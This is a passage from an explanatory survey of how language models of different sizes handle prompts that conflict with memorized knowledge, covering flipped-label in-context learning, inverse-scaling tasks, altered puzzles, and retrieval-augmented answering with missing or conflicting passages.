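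In a larger study, the size of the measured conflict effect depended heavily on the grader. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) had nine models turn true and false data into sentences, which were graded on a five-point scale for faithfulness to the data. Kimi K3 scored the sentences from false data 0.05 points lower than those from true data. When DeepSeek V4 Pro graded the same sentences, the difference was 0.18 points, more than three times as large, but its grades agreed less well with human ones.

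### Which conditions have been compared across sizes

Coherence is the explanation with the best evidence. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models fluent passages, which raised the probability of the false answer by 1 to 57 percentage points, with a median of 19. So the direction of the effect doesn't depend on model size, at least up to 32 billion parameters. But length may explain part of the effect, since an unrelated paragraph had about as large an effect in Pythia.

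Xie and colleagues tested two model families at two sizes each. With edited passages, the larger model in each family kept its stored answer more often, which they attribute to greater sensitivity to incoherent text. The table gives the memorization ratios with fluent passages. StrategyQA is a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning.

| Model | Two against (PopQA) | One for, two against (PopQA) | One for, two against (StrategyQA) |
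|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 2.6% | 34.6% | 70.8% |
| Llama2-70B | 3.0% | 21.6% | 48.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.7% | 29.5% | 86.1% |
| Vicuna-33B | 4.6% | 49.5% | 52.0% |

When both passages opposed the stored answer, size made almost no difference on PopQA. With mixed evidence, the larger Llama relied less on its stored answer and the larger Vicuna relied on it more, while on StrategyQA both larger models relied on it less. Two pairs of old models can't establish a trend, especially since each model had its own set of questions, built from its own answers. But the results are a reason to be cautious about the tests with capitals and edited names. If larger models are better at noticing clumsy edits, some of their apparent resistance to correction comes from the way researchers made the passages.

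The evidence on plausibility is weaker. Sun and colleagues tested two sizes of OLMo2 and two of Qwen2.5, but each model again had its own set of questions, from 177 for the smaller OLMo2 to 7,250 for GPT-5.2. Kochelka and colleagues gave the same data to models of 1.7 to 122 billion parameters. The penalty for false data was tiny in every size group, from 0.07 points in the smallest models to 0.02 in the largest. But they compared true data with false data without grading how believable the false data were. The models also only had to restate the data.

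The remaining conditions have no usable comparison of model sizes. Chen and colleagues varied the number of passages but used only one size of T5. The tests of how models respond to an earlier answer in the conversation, and to instructions to prefer one source, used one model from each family. GPT-5.5 followed the instruction to use its own knowledge far better than DeepSeek V3 did, but the two differ in post-training and much else. Luo and colleagues also tested one model per family, and they list comparisons within a family as future work.

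## New rules, labels and definitions given in the prompt

A prompt can also supply a rule, and researchers have compared model sizes more often in this case. A model can follow a false sentence about the capital of Poland by copying the word "London" from it, but following a rule requires more than copying a word. If a user defines "positive" as an unfavorable film review and "negative" as a favorable one, the model must still judge each new review and then apply the reversed label.

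Rules also remove much of the doubt about which answer is right, because a user who defines a term for a task is deciding how to use it, not making a factual claim that could be false. Definitions differ for good reasons. Researchers at Caltech tested models on five datasets of online comments, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive text. A model that applied one definition to all five would misclassify some comments, even if that definition was sensible.

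### Flipped and unrelated labels

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues taught models new rules by example. They used six tasks with two possible labels each, such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative. Each prompt contained 32 examples, 16 per label, followed by a new case to classify. In the hardest version, every example had the wrong label, and the model had to infer the swap from the examples because the prompt did not mention it.

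They scored the answers against the ordinary labels, so a low score means the model followed the flipped labels. Guessing gives 50%. If a model flipped every answer, it would score 20% if it scores 80% with ordinary examples, and 0% if it is a perfect classifier.

OpenAI's 2022 model text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with ordinary examples and 22.5% with examples whose labels were flipped. Flipping every answer would have given 9.7%, so the model applied the new rule in most but not all cases. Small models' scores barely changed and often stayed above 50%.

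The link with size is less clear than it appears from these numbers. OpenAI had not disclosed the size of text-davinci-002. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, fell only to about 50%, so the examples canceled its preference for the ordinary labels without reversing it. Jerry Wei and colleagues counted it as a "small" model because it behaved like one, which makes their conclusion that only large models can flip labels partly circular. Google's PaLM models are better evidence because all three sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters) had the same training data. The lowest PaLM score with flipped labels was 31%.

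A small model might fail this test because it can't give up the usual meaning of "positive", or because it can't learn any rule from examples. To separate these two explanations, the researchers replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no usual meaning in these tasks. Small models lost much more accuracy from this change than large ones. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM's two smaller versions did no better than guessing, while the largest did much better. Large models therefore do better partly because they can learn the rule from the examples.

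Instruction tuning made models better at learning unrelated labels from the prompt but worse at following flipped ones. With unrelated labels, the 8-billion-parameter version of Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned PaLM, scored 9.6 points higher than ordinary PaLM of the same size and nearly matched the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. With flipped labels, no Flan-PaLM model fell below 50%. This may depend on the kind of instruction tuning, since text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's instruction-following models, flipped its answers well. One proposed remedy is symbol tuning, further training on examples with arbitrary labels.

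### Flipped labels in newer small models

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the experiment with eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters and at most eight examples per prompt. The models' "semantic override rate" was exactly zero in every test, so the paper concludes that models of this size can't override the usual meaning of a label.

That rate would be zero for any model. It is defined as

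P(answer = true label and answer = flipped label)

and the flipped label always differs from the true one, so no answer can match both. The accuracy figures are more informative. In the table, the first number is accuracy with eight correctly labeled examples and the second is accuracy with eight flipped ones.

| Model | Film reviews (SST-2) | Film reviews (IMDB) | Hate speech (ETHOS) |
|---|---|---|---|
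| Gemma 3 1B, instruct | 84.2% → 66.9% | 83.2% → 59.2% | 73.0% → 35.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruct | 90.7% → 81.6% | 92.2% → 81.1% | 69.1% → 57.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruct | 93.1% → 63.0% | 95.0% → 57.4% | 75.1% → 43.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 91.9% → 37.4% | 92.2% → 41.1% | 75.2% → 34.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 92.5% → 47.4% | 93.7% → 48.4% | 66.8% → 53.7% |

Six of the eight models fell below 50% on at least one two-label task that they did well on with correct examples. The Llama base model fell below 50% on all three tasks in the table. It had a quarter as many examples as Jerry Wei and colleagues gave the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which never fell clearly below 50%. The tasks only partly overlap, but a parameter threshold that held for models from 2020 evidently doesn't hold for newer ones.

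On the film reviews in SST-2, the Llama base model's accuracy fell from 78.5% with one flipped-label example to 66.4% with four and 37.4% with eight, so more examples might have lowered it further.

Gemma's results show no steady trend with size. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, moved most on film reviews and the smallest moved most on hate speech, while the middle one moved least on all three tasks. Instruction tuning had a more consistent effect. Llama's base version moved further than its instruct version on every task in the table, which agrees with the results for Flan-PaLM.

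Each prompt also began with an instruction to classify the review's sentiment as POS or NEG, which the examples contradicted by reversing the labels. A model that kept to the ordinary labels was therefore following the instruction, which may be why the instruct version of Llama flipped its labels less often.

### Three tasks on which larger models did worse

Other experiments suggest that larger models are worse at following new rules. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which performance falls as models grow. It awarded 11 prizes from 99 submissions. In three of the winning tasks, the prompt asks for something that conflicts with text the model has memorized. Scoring compares the probabilities the model assigns to two answers to each question, so guessing gives 50%. Human checkers agreed with the expected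 answers every time.

In *Resisting Correction*, the prompt tells the model to repeat its input and shows some ordinary sentences repeated word for word. It then gives a sentence with an error, such as "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions". The right next word in the repetition is "prios", and the wrong one is "priors". The task tests whether the model corrects the user's text, not how it responds when a user corrects it.

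Small models usually repeated the error, and larger ones replaced it more often. Accuracy partly recovered at larger sizes in PaLM, in Meta's OPT, and in DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, but Chinchilla was the only family whose largest model beat its smallest. The decline was steeper in two families that OpenAI and Anthropic had trained further on human ratings, although such training is meant to make models follow instructions.

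*Memo Trap* asks for a new ending to a famous phrase. One prompt asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and begins it with "Absence makes the heart grow". The model should choose "heavy" over "fonder". In most model families, accuracy fell with every increase in size. OPT and PaLM improved slightly at their largest sizes, but both began above chance and finished below it. GPT-4 also scored below chance, and lower than every GPT-3 model. The task somewhat overstates the failure, because a model could choose "fonder" and still end the sentence with "heavy".

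*Redefine* gives a familiar symbol a new meaning. A typical prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, which should now be 4. Another tells the model to treat numbers as text without computing anything, then asks for the first digit of 998+109, which should be 9 even though the sum begins with 1. The results were noisy, but in every family the largest model did worse than the smallest. In more than half of the families, including Chinchilla and PaLM, the largest model scored at or below chance.

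McKenzie and colleagues attribute all three results to a strong prior, meaning that larger models have learned the usual text more firmly and so give the prompt less weight. Copying also explains part of the results, because the right answer often appears in the prompt, as with "prios" and the 4 in "462", and a small model can score well by copying it without processing the instruction. The flipped-label test prevents this because both labels appear equally often in the examples, so copying alone can't pick the right one.

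### Curves that turn upward

Jason Wei, Najoung Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 prize tasks on PaLM models of up to 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the original contest. As the models got larger, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and still fell on four, including Redefine.

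They also tried adding one solved example to the prompt, and then one example with written reasoning.

| Task and prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction, original | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% |
| One added example | 95.2% | 90.9% | 96.6% | 98.4% |
| Example with reasoning | 0.8% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 98.1% |
| Memo Trap, original | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
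| One added example | 55.9% | 38.3% | 44.1% | 57.8% |
| Example with reasoning | 4.5% | 77.1% | 90.4% | 82.5% |
| Redefine, original | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| One added example | 64.8% | 68.2% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| Example with reasoning | 47.8% | 62.5% | 64.8% | 71.4% |

A task can have a U-shaped curve even if the largest model still does poorly on it. With the original prompts, PaLM-540B did worse than the smallest model on all three tasks and scored below chance on Memo Trap.

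The smallest model is also a poor starting point for the curves because it was trained on 40 billion tokens, compared with 780 billion for each of the others. Without it, accuracy on Resisting Correction rises with size, from 72.8% to 82.7%. Accuracy on Redefine still falls, from 64.7% to 44.1%, so that decline can't be due to differences in the amount of training text.

The distinction between "inverse" and "U-shaped" is also imprecise. In Prompt Injection, one of the four inverse tasks, the model is supposed to copy a sentence that contains a new command. The loss, where lower is better, rose from 0.3 in the smallest PaLM to 2.2 in the third-smallest, then fell to 1.7 in the largest, a partial recovery much like the one on Memo Trap.

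A single example changed the results for Redefine more than model size did. It raised PaLM-540B's score from 44.1% to 69.1%, and the four models then scored almost the same. An earlier version of the paper reported that Redefine still showed inverse scaling with one example, but that result came from an error in the contest's dataset. Scaling on the other three inverse tasks became U-shaped with one example.

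This helps reconcile the results of the prize tasks with those of the flipped-label experiments, in which the models saw 32 examples. A large base model can apply an unusual rule, but a one-line instruction may not be enough to make it do so. Base models learn to continue text, and redefining π as 462 is an odd way to begin a text. An example makes it clearer that the rest of the text will follow the rule.

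Jason Wei and colleagues tested the effect of written reasoning by giving models the same example with and without it. The reasoning helped most on Memo Trap, where the 62-billion-parameter model reached 90.4%. On Redefine, PaLM-540B gained only about six points. The figures for the smallest model are misleading, because with reasoning the model had to write its answer in an exact form instead of choosing between two options. Its 0.8% on Resisting Correction reflects trouble with the format, so the steep rise after it does not show that the larger models suddenly became able to repeat a sentence.

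Written reasoning sometimes helped a smaller model more than a larger one. Another of the inverse tasks, Pattern Match Suppression, asks for an alternating sequence with an unexpected ending, so the right continuation of "A, B, A, B, A" is another A. With the original prompt, every PaLM model except the smallest got at most 0.1% right. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model got 87.1% right and the 540-billion-parameter model got 52.2%.

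### The distractor-task explanation

Jason Wei and colleagues suggest that each prize task contains an easier "distractor task" that leads to the wrong answer. For example, one of the contest's questions about negation asks what a beagle is *not* a type of, and offers "dog" and "pigeon". A small model can't handle the question and guesses. A medium-sized model knows that beagles are dogs but misses the "not", so it chooses "dog" and does worse than chance. A large enough model also understands the "not" and chooses "pigeon".

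Performance would then fall while models learn the distractor task and rise once they master the real one. The proposed division for the three tasks about memorized text is as follows.

| Task | Distractor task | Real task |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Write the most likely continuation | Repeat the input exactly |
| Memo Trap | Complete the famous quote | Give it a different ending |
| Redefine | Use the ordinary definition | Use the new definition |

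Jason Wei and colleagues call this account speculative and did not test it. They note that measuring each model's performance on the distractor task alone would be an imperfect test, because the two tasks can also affect each other.

The account fits the negation task better than two of the three tasks in the table. It predicts that small models score near chance, but the smallest PaLM got 92.6% on Resisting Correction and 71.5% on Redefine. Either copying from the prompt or a weak memory of the usual text would explain these scores without assuming that the model fails at both tasks.

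A cleaner test would be to define a made-up symbol as 462 in one prompt, redefine π as 462 in another, and give both prompts to models of every size. If performance improved with model size for the made-up symbol but declined for π, the ordinary meaning of π would be the obstacle. If it declined for both, something else about the instruction would be the cause.

### The prize tasks on newer models

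*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on nine of the prize tasks, varying how long each model reasoned before answering. On Resisting Correction, all three did better with more reasoning. On Redefine, Claude Sonnet 4 improved and the other two stayed about level. On Memo Trap, the OpenAI models improved, while Claude's accuracy dropped when it started using extended reasoning and then stayed steady.

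All three models also scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, a logic task from the contest on which PaLM's 8-billion-parameter model had scored 0%, so some of the old failures have gone. But the experiment compared short and long reasoning within each model, so it can't show whether larger models still do worse on Redefine.

Newer tests of redefinition do compare models by scale. In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) assigned new values to well-known physical constants and units of measure, then asked questions that depended on them. Larger models performed worse and showed more false confidence. Prompt style and answer format affected the results, but neither stopped models from falling back on memorized values. This study is the closest successor to Redefine and found the same trend.

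In code, the results depend on the kind of change the prompt makes. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) tested programs in which the first line swaps two Python functions, such as `len`, which returns a length, and `print`, which displays a value. After the swap, a program must call `len(print(x))` to display the length of x. Larger models preferred the usual `print(len(x))`, which was now wrong.

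The French study of a renamed NumPy library found the opposite in 2026. When the documentation stated the renaming rule, larger models lost far fewer of their successes. The new names in that study had no older meaning, whereas swapped names are both still valid and strongly associated with their old uses. The NumPy prompt also included an explicit instruction to follow the documentation, while the 2023 prompt contained only a line of code, and the model had to work out what followed from it. These differences and three years of progress could each explain the contrast.

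Only a minority of tasks ever showed such failures. The prize rewarded people for finding them, so its 11 winners are weak evidence of how common they are. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) notes that inverse scaling occurred on 12 of the 204 tasks in BIG-Bench, a broad collection. In the paper's own tests, larger models did worse on 7.7% of benchmark problems. After testing different prompts, the paper attributes this to how the models were prompted rather than to a lack of ability. The gain from a single example on Redefine supports a similar reading.

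### Familiar problems with one condition changed

Newer studies change a condition in a well-known problem and test whether the model solves the changed version. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), the best of 11 models solved classic puzzles almost perfectly but did far worse on slightly altered ones. A common error was to give the solution to the original puzzle. Prompts that asked for structured thinking reliably helped but did not close the gap.

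Gema and colleagues disguised trivial questions as famous paradoxes. For example, they told models that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance of a shared birthday, and then asked how many rooms there are. The answer is one. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 did worse when told to reason for longer. In their written reasoning, they often started by naming the paradox and then applied its complicated solution.

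Adding irrelevant mathematical puzzles to these questions raised accuracy, most of all in o3, probably because the puzzles made the paradox harder to recognize. Since irrelevant material normally makes a question harder, this is good evidence that the familiar wording caused the errors.

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared models with and without their long reasoning mode. They altered 84 competition mathematics problems and wrote 80 puzzles based on ten classic ones. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. Some reasoning models treated the rabbits as only temporarily infertile and produced the Fibonacci sequence from the original puzzle. The table gives the share of correct answers on the puzzles and on 50 altered problems from MATH500, a mathematics benchmark.

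| Model | Puzzles, reasoning off | Puzzles, reasoning on | Mathematics, reasoning off | Mathematics, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 47.1% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% | 53.5% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 (off), R1 (on) | 54.0% | 50.6% | 47.0% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 49.8% | 48.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 36.0% | 32.0% |

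Long reasoning lowered every model's score here, though it made almost no difference to Gemini. In one pair of models outside the table, the reasoning model did better. QwQ-32B, which is built on Qwen2.5-32B, scored 38.4% on the puzzles, compared with 30.2% for the original. With reasoning "off", the models were still told to think step by step, so the comparison is between short and long reasoning. This may be why the result differs from the one in *PHANTOM RECALL*, where asking models to think helped.

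Most responses showed signs that the model had processed the changed condition. Jang and colleagues had another model check for this in the first 15 paragraphs of each response. With reasoning on, 97.4% of Qwen3-235B's responses to the puzzles showed these signs, but only 38.5% of those responses reached the right answer. With reasoning off, fewer responses showed them (86.2%), but 74.2% of those were correct. The model therefore abandoned the new condition after processing it, sometimes by treating it as a typing error.

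A model can reasonably suspect an error when a question differs from a famous one by a single word, because users do make mistakes. To test whether this suspicion explains the failures, Jang and colleagues told Qwen3-32B that the problem had no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions. Its accuracy on altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, depending on the wording. It still got more than half of the problems wrong, so suspicion explains at most some of the failures.

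Cutting the reasoning short worked better, but it made the model much less accurate on the original problems. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-32B after 2,000 tokens, it solved 51.5% of the altered AIME problems, up from 29.6%, while its accuracy on the original versions fell from 72.8% to 28.7%. Such a model needs long reasoning to solve the original problems, so a developer can't simply remove it.

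The two Qwen3 models allow a rough comparison of sizes. With reasoning off, the larger model did slightly worse on the puzzles and better on MATH500. With reasoning on, the two were level on the puzzles, but the larger model did worse on the altered mathematics, by about 7 points on MATH500 and 9 on AIME (20.8% against 29.6%). Size may not explain the difference, because the reported error ranges overlap and Qwen3-235B uses only part of its network for each token. All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show how often the strongest models of late 2026 make the same mistake.

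## Answering from retrieved passages, including incomplete ones

Most of the experiments so far used false passages or altered problems. In retrieval-augmented generation, the passages are usually true, but they may cover the wrong year or leave out the detail the user wants. Suppose someone asks who scored in the 2026 World Cup final, and the search returns a match report, a preview and an article about the 2022 final. The model has to find the scorer in the match report without taking a name from the 2022 article, and if it cites a source, it should cite the match report. If the search missed the match report, the model should say that the other two articles don't answer the question. Model size may affect these abilities differently.

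### Finding the answer

In Or's test of extraction, even the smallest Qwen2.5 model almost always succeeded when given a true passage. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) tested the same family and got nearly the opposite result. The test used 756 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining facts. Each model answered first without text, then with ordinary search results, and then with an "oracle" passage that contained the right answer.

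| Model | Right without a passage | Newly right, search results | Newly right, oracle passage | Still right, oracle passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9.0% | 4.6% | 10.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.6% | 6.2% | 12.8% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.5% | 8.0% | 14.6% | 58.4% |

The "newly right" columns cover only questions the model got wrong without a passage, and the last column covers only those it got right without one. By these figures, a 7-billion-parameter model fails to extract an answer from the passage about 85% of the time.

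That is probably far too pessimistic, because many oracle passages may not have answered the question. They came from about 2% of English Wikipedia, yet 75.6% of the original 1,000 questions had a passage containing the answer's text. A sample that small would seldom include the article a question was about, so many passages may only have mentioned an answer such as "Denmark" in passing. Models that said they couldn't tell from the context, as the 7B model did in 24% of its failures, may often have been right. Pandey concedes that some mentions may be incidental, but reports that dropping the lowest-scoring 15% of passages changed little.

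The scoring was also strict, rejecting "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which was selected as the capital in 1908" because the expected answer was just "Canberra". Accepting such replies would raise the 7B model's score from 14.6% to about 21%. Or's test was too lenient because its threshold for success was low. The true rate probably lies between the two tests' results, and neither test showed a large effect of model size within the Qwen family.

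The loss of correct answers that a model could already give is harder to attribute to the test setup. The prompt told models to answer from the context, so some of the loss may have come from following that instruction. But when a different prompt allowed the 3B model to use its own knowledge, its accuracy with search results was only 12.5%, compared with 12.0% under the original prompt and 19.5% without search results. Pandey ran the Qwen models in a compressed 4-bit form, which may have lowered their accuracy, but Llama 3.1 8B, run without that compression, also became less accurate with search results, falling from 24.0% to 17.5%.

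### How much retrieval helps at each size

The net gain in accuracy from retrieval depends on three quantities:

gain = (1 − k) × u − k × h

Here k is the share of questions that the model can already answer, u is the share of the remaining questions that it gets right with the retrieved text, and h is the share of its known answers that it loses with that text. In the Qwen models, u rose with size and h fell, which increases the gain. But k also rose, which reduces the gain because fewer questions are left for the text to help with and more correct answers can be lost.

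In Pandey's test, these effects nearly canceled out. The oracle passages added about 4.0 points to accuracy at 1.5 billion parameters, 4.9 at 3 billion and 4.2 at 7 billion. Ordinary search results lowered accuracy by 1.6, 1.9 and 2.9 points respectively. The largest model therefore lost the most, even though it used passages best.

The formula also allows the gain to peak at a middle size. *SePer* (2025) found such a peak on both simple questions and multi-step ones. It suggests that medium-sized models know less than large ones to begin with and absorb retrieved text better than small ones.

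Recent results from larger models fit this account. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tested models on 250 questions about inertial confinement fusion, which produces nuclear fusion by compressing fuel. Retrieval raised the mean score of Google's Gemma 4 from 34.7 to 48.5 with one search system and 49.4 with another, mainly by reducing serious errors. The larger GPT-5.4 barely improved. Even with retrieval, Gemma scored below the four best models.

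The value of k depends on the subject as well as the model. Pandey cites a 2023 study by Mallen and colleagues of how the benefit of retrieval varies with a subject's popularity. By the formula, retrieval should help most with obscure subjects, because k is low for them even in large models. Pandey tried to include 500 questions about such subjects, but the searches found no passage with the answer to any of them, so search can fail on the questions where it should help most.

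The most controlled comparison of sizes comes from Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, who trained their own models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, set aside other text from the same collection as a searchable store, and gave each model five retrieved passages per question. They then fitted this law to the loss L, a measure of how improbable the model finds the right answer:

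L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C × (N/10⁹)^(−δ) × ((D/N)/10)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR/10⁹)

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and R the number of tokens in the store. P is the loss without retrieval, and the rest of the right-hand side is the gain from retrieval. A positive δ means the gain shrinks as models grow. δ was positive on seven of nine benchmarks. On Natural Questions it was 0.604, so a model ten times larger, with the same amount of training text per parameter, gains about a quarter as much from retrieval.

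Accuracy on multiple-choice questions gave the opposite result, with larger and longer-trained models gaining more. Both results can hold because a passage can make the right answer much more probable without the model choosing it. For example, if a passage raises the probability of the right option from 1% to 5% and that of a wrong one from 2% to 8%, the loss falls sharply but the model still answers wrongly. Singh and colleagues found that passages raised the right answer's probability more in smaller models but increased its advantage over the alternatives more in larger ones. The multiple-choice result is more relevant to users because they care about accuracy, though it covers only models of up to 3 billion parameters.

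In models with at least 728 million parameters, retrieval from text they had already trained on gave 72% to 92% of the gain from retrieval from new text. A passage can therefore help a model even when it contains nothing new, presumably because the model stored the information too weakly to recall it unaided.

### Noticing that the answer is missing

A model can read a passage well and still fail to notice that the answer isn't there. To study this, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if the information in it allows a plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

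One study labeled 115 difficult question-context pairs by hand and sorted five models' replies into correct answers, refusals and wrong answers.

| Model | Correct, sufficient | Wrong, sufficient | Correct, insufficient | Declined, insufficient | Wrong, insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
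| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Joren and colleagues conclude that larger models do very well with sufficient context but often answer wrongly instead of declining when it is insufficient. The table supports the first claim, but the second is true of only some large models, and the tendency doesn't follow size. With insufficient context, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered wrongly about twice as often as Flash, Google's lighter model, while GPT-4o did so least often. Only 52 contexts were insufficient, so the gap between the two Gemini models is 21 wrong answers against 10. Among these models, the companies disclose only Gemma's size.

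Retrieved text can also make a model less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, while GPT-4o's rate fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of the decrease is desirable because the text often contains the answer, but the models also gave wrong answers when they could have declined.

For larger tests on three public datasets, Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label the contexts, after finding that it agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. On Musique, whose questions combine two to four facts from 20 snippets of text, Gemma answered 23.3% of questions correctly when the context was sufficient, compared with 83.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. On HotpotQA, where the contexts were shorter, they scored 64.1% and 67.5%. Gemma therefore seems to struggle mainly with long contexts. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?*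 (2026) similarly found that long, noisy contexts reduced small models' performance more than large models', although small models came close to larger systems when the retrieval suited the task.

A model can answer correctly even when the context is insufficient. On Musique, OpenAI's model was right 61.4% of the time in such cases. Sometimes it could recall the answer, guess between yes and no, or supply a missing link. For example, one context listed the actresses in a film, and the question asked which role one of them had played in the television series *Married... with Children*. Answering such a question from memory is helpful in a general chatbot but would be a fault in a legal or medical tool that must rely on its documents.

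A system that declined whenever the context was insufficient would not give these correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its own confidence to decide when to decline. Among the questions answered, this raised the share answered correctly by 2% to 10%, though the label made no difference for Gemma on Musique.

### FaithEval

In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) removed the ambiguity about whether models may answer from memory by telling them to use only the context and to answer "unknown" if it did not contain the information. They had GPT-4o rewrite about 2,400 contexts from ten existing question sets to remove the answer. One context gave the shares of Dallas commuters who carpooled and who used transit in 2015, and the question was which group was larger in 2009.

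In a second task, the models had to reply "conflict" to 1,500 contexts, each containing an original document and an edited one that supported a different answer. The table pairs smaller and larger models from the same family.

| Family | Sizes | Answer missing | Documents conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 (Microsoft) | 3.8B → 14B | 13.4% → 25.3% | 2.6% → 4.0% |
| Llama 3 | 8B → 70B | 30.8% → 48.2% | 23.7% → 42.9% |
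| Llama 3.1 | 8B → 70B | 38.8% → 49.1% | 37.2% → 56.3% |
| Gemma 2 | 9B → 27B | 50.7% → 54.8% | 27.1% → 24.9% |
| Command R (Cohere) | 35B → 104B | 40.9% → 40.1% | 44.3% → 51.1% |
| GPT-4o | mini → full, undisclosed | 53.0% → 59.9% | 57.0% → 93.2% |

The larger model did better in five of the six pairs on each task. Ming and colleagues nevertheless stress that larger models aren't necessarily more faithful to the context, which is true when comparing models from different families. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters recognized slightly more missing answers than Llama 3.1 with 70 billion.

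Accuracy on ordinary passages was a poor predictor of whether a model would answer "unknown" when the information was missing. Phi-3 with 14 billion parameters scored 75.8% on the original contexts, close to the best model's 80.1%, but gave the exact answer "unknown" in only 7.4% of cases with missing information. The 25.3% in the table comes from more lenient scoring, which accepts other wordings and counts any reply containing the word "not". Under strict scoring, the larger Phi-3 model scored barely higher than the smaller one (7.4% against 6.3%). The scoring method made little difference to the results for the Llama, Gemma and GPT-4o models.

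Asking the models to explain their reasoning improved results on both tasks, but the best score on missing answers was still only 71.8%. These models are all from 2024, so the scores are out of date. The comparison within model families is more useful, and it suggests that size helps, but less than the choice of family does.

The third task paired about 1,000 school science questions with passages that argued for a wrong answer, such as one claiming that a branch floats because wood is magnetic. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without a passage. With one, it gave the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time, while people could find that answer 95% of the time. GPT-4o did not follow the instruction to use only the context, though most users would want a model to reject such a claim. *Thomson* (2026), which applies FaithEval with legal work in mind, uses only the tasks on missing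 and conflicting information.

### Choosing between similar documents

Models are better at recognizing that two documents contradict each other when the prompt says that they might, but the same warning can lower accuracy when there is no conflict. When Ming and colleagues added it to questions with ordinary contexts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%.

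Documents can also be similar without contradicting each other, like reports on the 2022 and 2026 finals. A model then has to match the year, person or company in the question to the right document, and a warning about conflicts would not help. A model can similarly pick the wrong name from a single passage. In one of Pandey's examples, the 3B model was asked who directed *Schindler's List* and answered "Liam Neeson", who starred in it. Such mistakes accounted for 8% of that model's failures.

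Stronger models that search the web also make such mistakes. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* reports that failed retrieval caused 38.8% of AI agents' errors. The next most common cause was a source on the right topic whose details did not answer the question. Gemini 3 Flash, the lighter model, answered 95.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 93.7%. These figures cover both searching and answering, so they don't isolate how well each model tells similar documents apart.

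There is less evidence on how model size affects choosing the wrong document than on how it affects handling missing answers. Small models do worse with long, noisy contexts, and the older Llama2-7B was far more sensitive to the order of passages than GPT-4. Either weakness could lead a model to the wrong document, but a proper test would give models of several sizes the same sets of near-identical records and vary only the detail that distinguishes them.

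### Citing the right part

A correct answer may come with the wrong citation. Researchers at Peking University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory built a benchmark called CiteVQA to detect this, according to The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers*. CiteVQA gives no credit for a correct answer that cites the wrong place in a document, because the model may have guessed or relied on memory.

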